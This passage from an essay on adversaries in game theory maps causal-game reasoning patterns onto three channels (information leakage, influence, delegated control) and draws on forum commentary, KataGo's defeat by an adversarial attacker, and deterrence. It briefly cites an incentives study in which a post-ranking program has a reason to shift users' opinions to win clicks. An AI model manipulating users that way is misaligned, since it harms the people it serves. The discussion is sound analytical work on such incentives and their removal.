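In revealing-denying, he controls whether she finds something out, but he doesn't have to know it himself. The prosecutor who chose which forensic tests to order was in this position.

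Pfeffer and Gal also proved a partial converse, that if a pattern appears in a diagram, the decision matters for some payoffs and probabilities. You can't tell from the diagram whether yours are among them. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives numbers for a game in which a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm, which can see only the degree, decides whether to hire. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The diagram contains signalling, but the degree can't cleanly separate the two types, because a lazy worker would still gain 3 by getting a degree if it led to a job. If university subtracted 6 for lazy workers, the diagram would be the same, but the firm could hire every graduate and nobody else, and only hard workers would enrol.

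### Matching the patterns to the channels

The theorem is about games in general, so applying it to adversaries takes interpretation. Suppose the adversary is the player whose decision we are examining. Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying all work through somebody else's decision, so they are kinds of influence when that decision is yours. Direct effect covers his use of power you granted. Leakage helps him make a decision he already cares about, and it appears as an arrow into that decision. It is not one of the patterns, because it doesn't explain why he cares about the decision.

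| Channel | Where it appears in the diagram | What the defence removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information leakage | An arrow from something you know or plan into his decision | That arrow (privacy) |
| Influence | A path from his decision through yours to his payoff | The arrow into your decision (blinding) |
| Delegated control | A path from his decision to his payoff that bypasses your decisions and depends on power you gave him | The power (disempowerment) |

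It is hard to add a fourth channel to this diagram, because arrows into the adversary's decision carry information, and every path from that decision to his payoff passes either through at least one of your decisions or through none of them.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to judge what an arrow is worth. A variable has value of information for a player if seeing it before he decides raises the best expected payoff he can reach. In the till game, seeing your diary raises your partner's average from £75 to £150 an evening, so the arrow from your diary to his choice of till is worth £75 an evening to him. But the method handles one decision at a time and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't account for how you would change your habits if you discovered the leak.

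A variable has value of control if a player could do better by setting how it behaves. The player may have no way to do that, so Everitt and colleagues define a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the player's decision through the variable to the player's payoff. In their example, a program chooses posts to win clicks. It could benefit from controlling the opinions users held before reading the posts, but it can only affect the opinions they form afterward, so it may have a reason to change those. Influence is the same kind of incentive when the variable is your decision.

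The match between patterns and channels is loosest for direct effect. A competitor who cuts prices also raises his own payoff by a path that doesn't pass through your decisions, and the diagram doesn't distinguish his power over prices from your partner's power over the joint account. To show the difference, you would have to add your earlier decision to make your partner a signatory.

Third parties cause a similar difficulty. Suppose your partner tells a landlord that you are nearly bankrupt, and the landlord lets the unit to the rival. Your partner has used signalling, but to influence the landlord's decision rather than yours. You leaked nothing, believed nothing false and granted no power. On the definitions used so far, he has harmed you without profiting through you. That is consistent, but it means the list is complete partly because the definitions exclude cases like this one.

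### What the theorem takes for granted

The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies excludes some real possibilities. Antos and Pfeffer (2008) give an example in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* that works just as well without its third player. One player sees a card that is equally likely to be high, medium or low, and announces a value. A second player hears the announcement and guesses the card, winning $30 if she is right. Whatever the card is, the announcer gets $10 if the second player guesses high, $5 if she guesses medium and $1 if she guesses low.

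The card doesn't affect the announcer's payoff, so under the restriction he ignores it. His announcement then gives her no information about the card, so she ignores the announcement. If she guesses at random, he averages about $5.33. In another equilibrium, he always announces "high" and she always guesses high. She is still right one time in three, so she has no reason to change her guess, and he gets $10 every time. His announcement matters to him in this equilibrium, although the decision fits none of the four patterns. The announcement is still influence, so the looser list of channels covers a case that the theorem leaves out.

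Real people may well respond to irrelevant signals. Antos and Pfeffer say it isn't clear whether people ignore them, and they planned experiments to find out. The theorem also concerns expected payoffs, whereas the cautious player studied by Artemov and Prud'homme compares worst cases, so an opponent can steer that player with true statements. Less rational victims give an adversary more ways to use influence, but these examples don't add a fourth channel.

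Searching a known diagram for the patterns can reveal routes that its author missed. Antos and Pfeffer did this for a game in which an employer twice offers a worker a price for a task. A bad worker may work hard the first time to earn a better second offer, much as the trading bot's attacker let it collect small profits before the theft. The employer can make a moderate first offer to learn more about what to offer next. This risks a poor result, but a very generous offer would reveal little about who is good because everybody would work hard.

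### Routes nobody has drawn

This kind of search follows only the arrows that somebody has drawn. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, and that changing relationships are hard to show in a diagram. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the game is common knowledge among all the players, but an adversary often depends on it not being common knowledge. In early 1942 the British would have drawn arrows from their plans to Colonel Fellers and from him to Washington, but none to Rommel.

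Some models relax this assumption. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes networks of influence diagrams, in which each player can have a different diagram of the same game. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, by Antos and Pfeffer, proposes applying the four patterns when players are unsure which game they are in. An analyst could use such tools to show that the British diagram lacked an arrow, but the tools would not have helped the British find the missing arrow.

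A commenter under *Paranoia*, whom others in the thread call Richard, thinks the central difficulty is that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can't account for an adversary who may hurt you in ways you can't model. He would start instead from Knightian uncertainty, in which you can't assign probabilities and may not even know what the possibilities are. Maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst case, doesn't solve the problem, because it considers only the outcomes you have listed and the adversary may do something else. It also doesn't allow for mild suspicion. Richard thinks the clearest cases of paranoia are those in which an adversary has also shaped your idea of how he might attack.

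habryka replied that no special theory of uncertainty is needed, and that it is enough to assume "a very large attack surface combined with a more intelligent adversary". (An attack surface is the set of all the points where an attack could come.) Richard answered that not knowing what the surface is puts you in a different position from having to guard a large one you know, such as a long border or every possible sequence of Go moves.

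Richard and habryka disagree less than this suggests. When someone else objected that a Bayesian can model the market for lemons, habryka sided with Richard on the wider point. Bayesian reasoning assumes the truth is among the hypotheses you are considering, and you can't write down an accurate hypothesis about an opponent who is smarter than you.

KataGo's defeats support habryka's claim that an attacker can win through a known surface. KataGo lost even though the rules fixed every move the attacker could make. The attacker wasn't the better player in general, so a long search for one weakness can make up for a lack of superior intelligence. But Richard's distinction matters when you choose a defence. You can search a known surface for weak points, as KataGo's programmers did. If you don't know the surface, you need protection that doesn't depend on foreseeing the attack, such as a spending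 cap or a rule that cancels unused approvals. Richard compares a bacterium, which lives among hostile chemicals and needs a strong boundary, with a cell inside a body, which can safely let much more in.

An adversary can take an unforeseen route without using a new channel. The stolen American code, the compiler's file name and the bot's fake wrappers all surprised their victims, yet each fits one or more of the three channels. These examples only modestly support the list, because people tend to notice and record cases they can already describe as leaks, deception or abuse of trust.

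An adversary can also exploit a victim's suspicion. Another commenter pointed out that a cult can teach its members to distrust everyone else until they believe only the cult, and that politicians can incite purges of their enemies. habryka agreed that an adversary can use people's methods of steadying themselves against them. These cases still count as influence, because the adversary is influencing whom the victim chooses to block.

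### Deterrence

*Paranoia* uses President Nixon's plan to end the Vietnam War as an example of becoming unpredictable. Nixon told an aide he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe "I might do anything to stop the war", including using nuclear weapons. Unnamed objected that Nixon was making a threat and had no particular problem with false information. habryka wasn't very happy with the example either. The commenter who counted five strategies under *Diagonalization* classed the plan mainly as vindictiveness, a threat to retaliate with some randomness added.

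That reading seems right, and it puts the plan outside the three defences. A threat of this kind makes it riskier for an enemy to learn your plans, mislead you or use power you gave him, but doesn't prevent him from doing so. Suppose a padded invoice is worth £500 to your partner and a lawsuit would cost him £5,000. If he cares only about money, he will leave the account alone when he thinks the chance that you will sue is above one in ten, although he can still sign the cheque.

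In a diagram, deterrence adds a decision of your own, whether to retaliate, which affects the adversary's payoff. This is the manipulation pattern, used by the defender. Other defences also change the adversary's incentives. For a program that picks posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. The program could still change people's opinions, but doing so would not increase its reward. The fixed budget for ten shops similarly removed your partner's incentive to overspend.

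A threat also has to be believable. If suing would cost you £8,000 and recover £1,000, your partner may conclude that you would never do it. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, and Hammond and colleagues show how to rule out equilibria that depend on one. Nixon had the same problem, since a nuclear attack could have been disastrous for the United States too. Seeming too angry to weigh the consequences was a way to make his threat believable, but it risked frightening the other side into something worse.

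Deterrence can conflict with privacy, because the adversary has to learn what you would do to him. Nixon, for example, intended to have word passed to Hanoi of what he might do. The adversary must also expect you to find out what he has done, so a business partner who believes you never read the invoices has little reason to fear a lawsuit.
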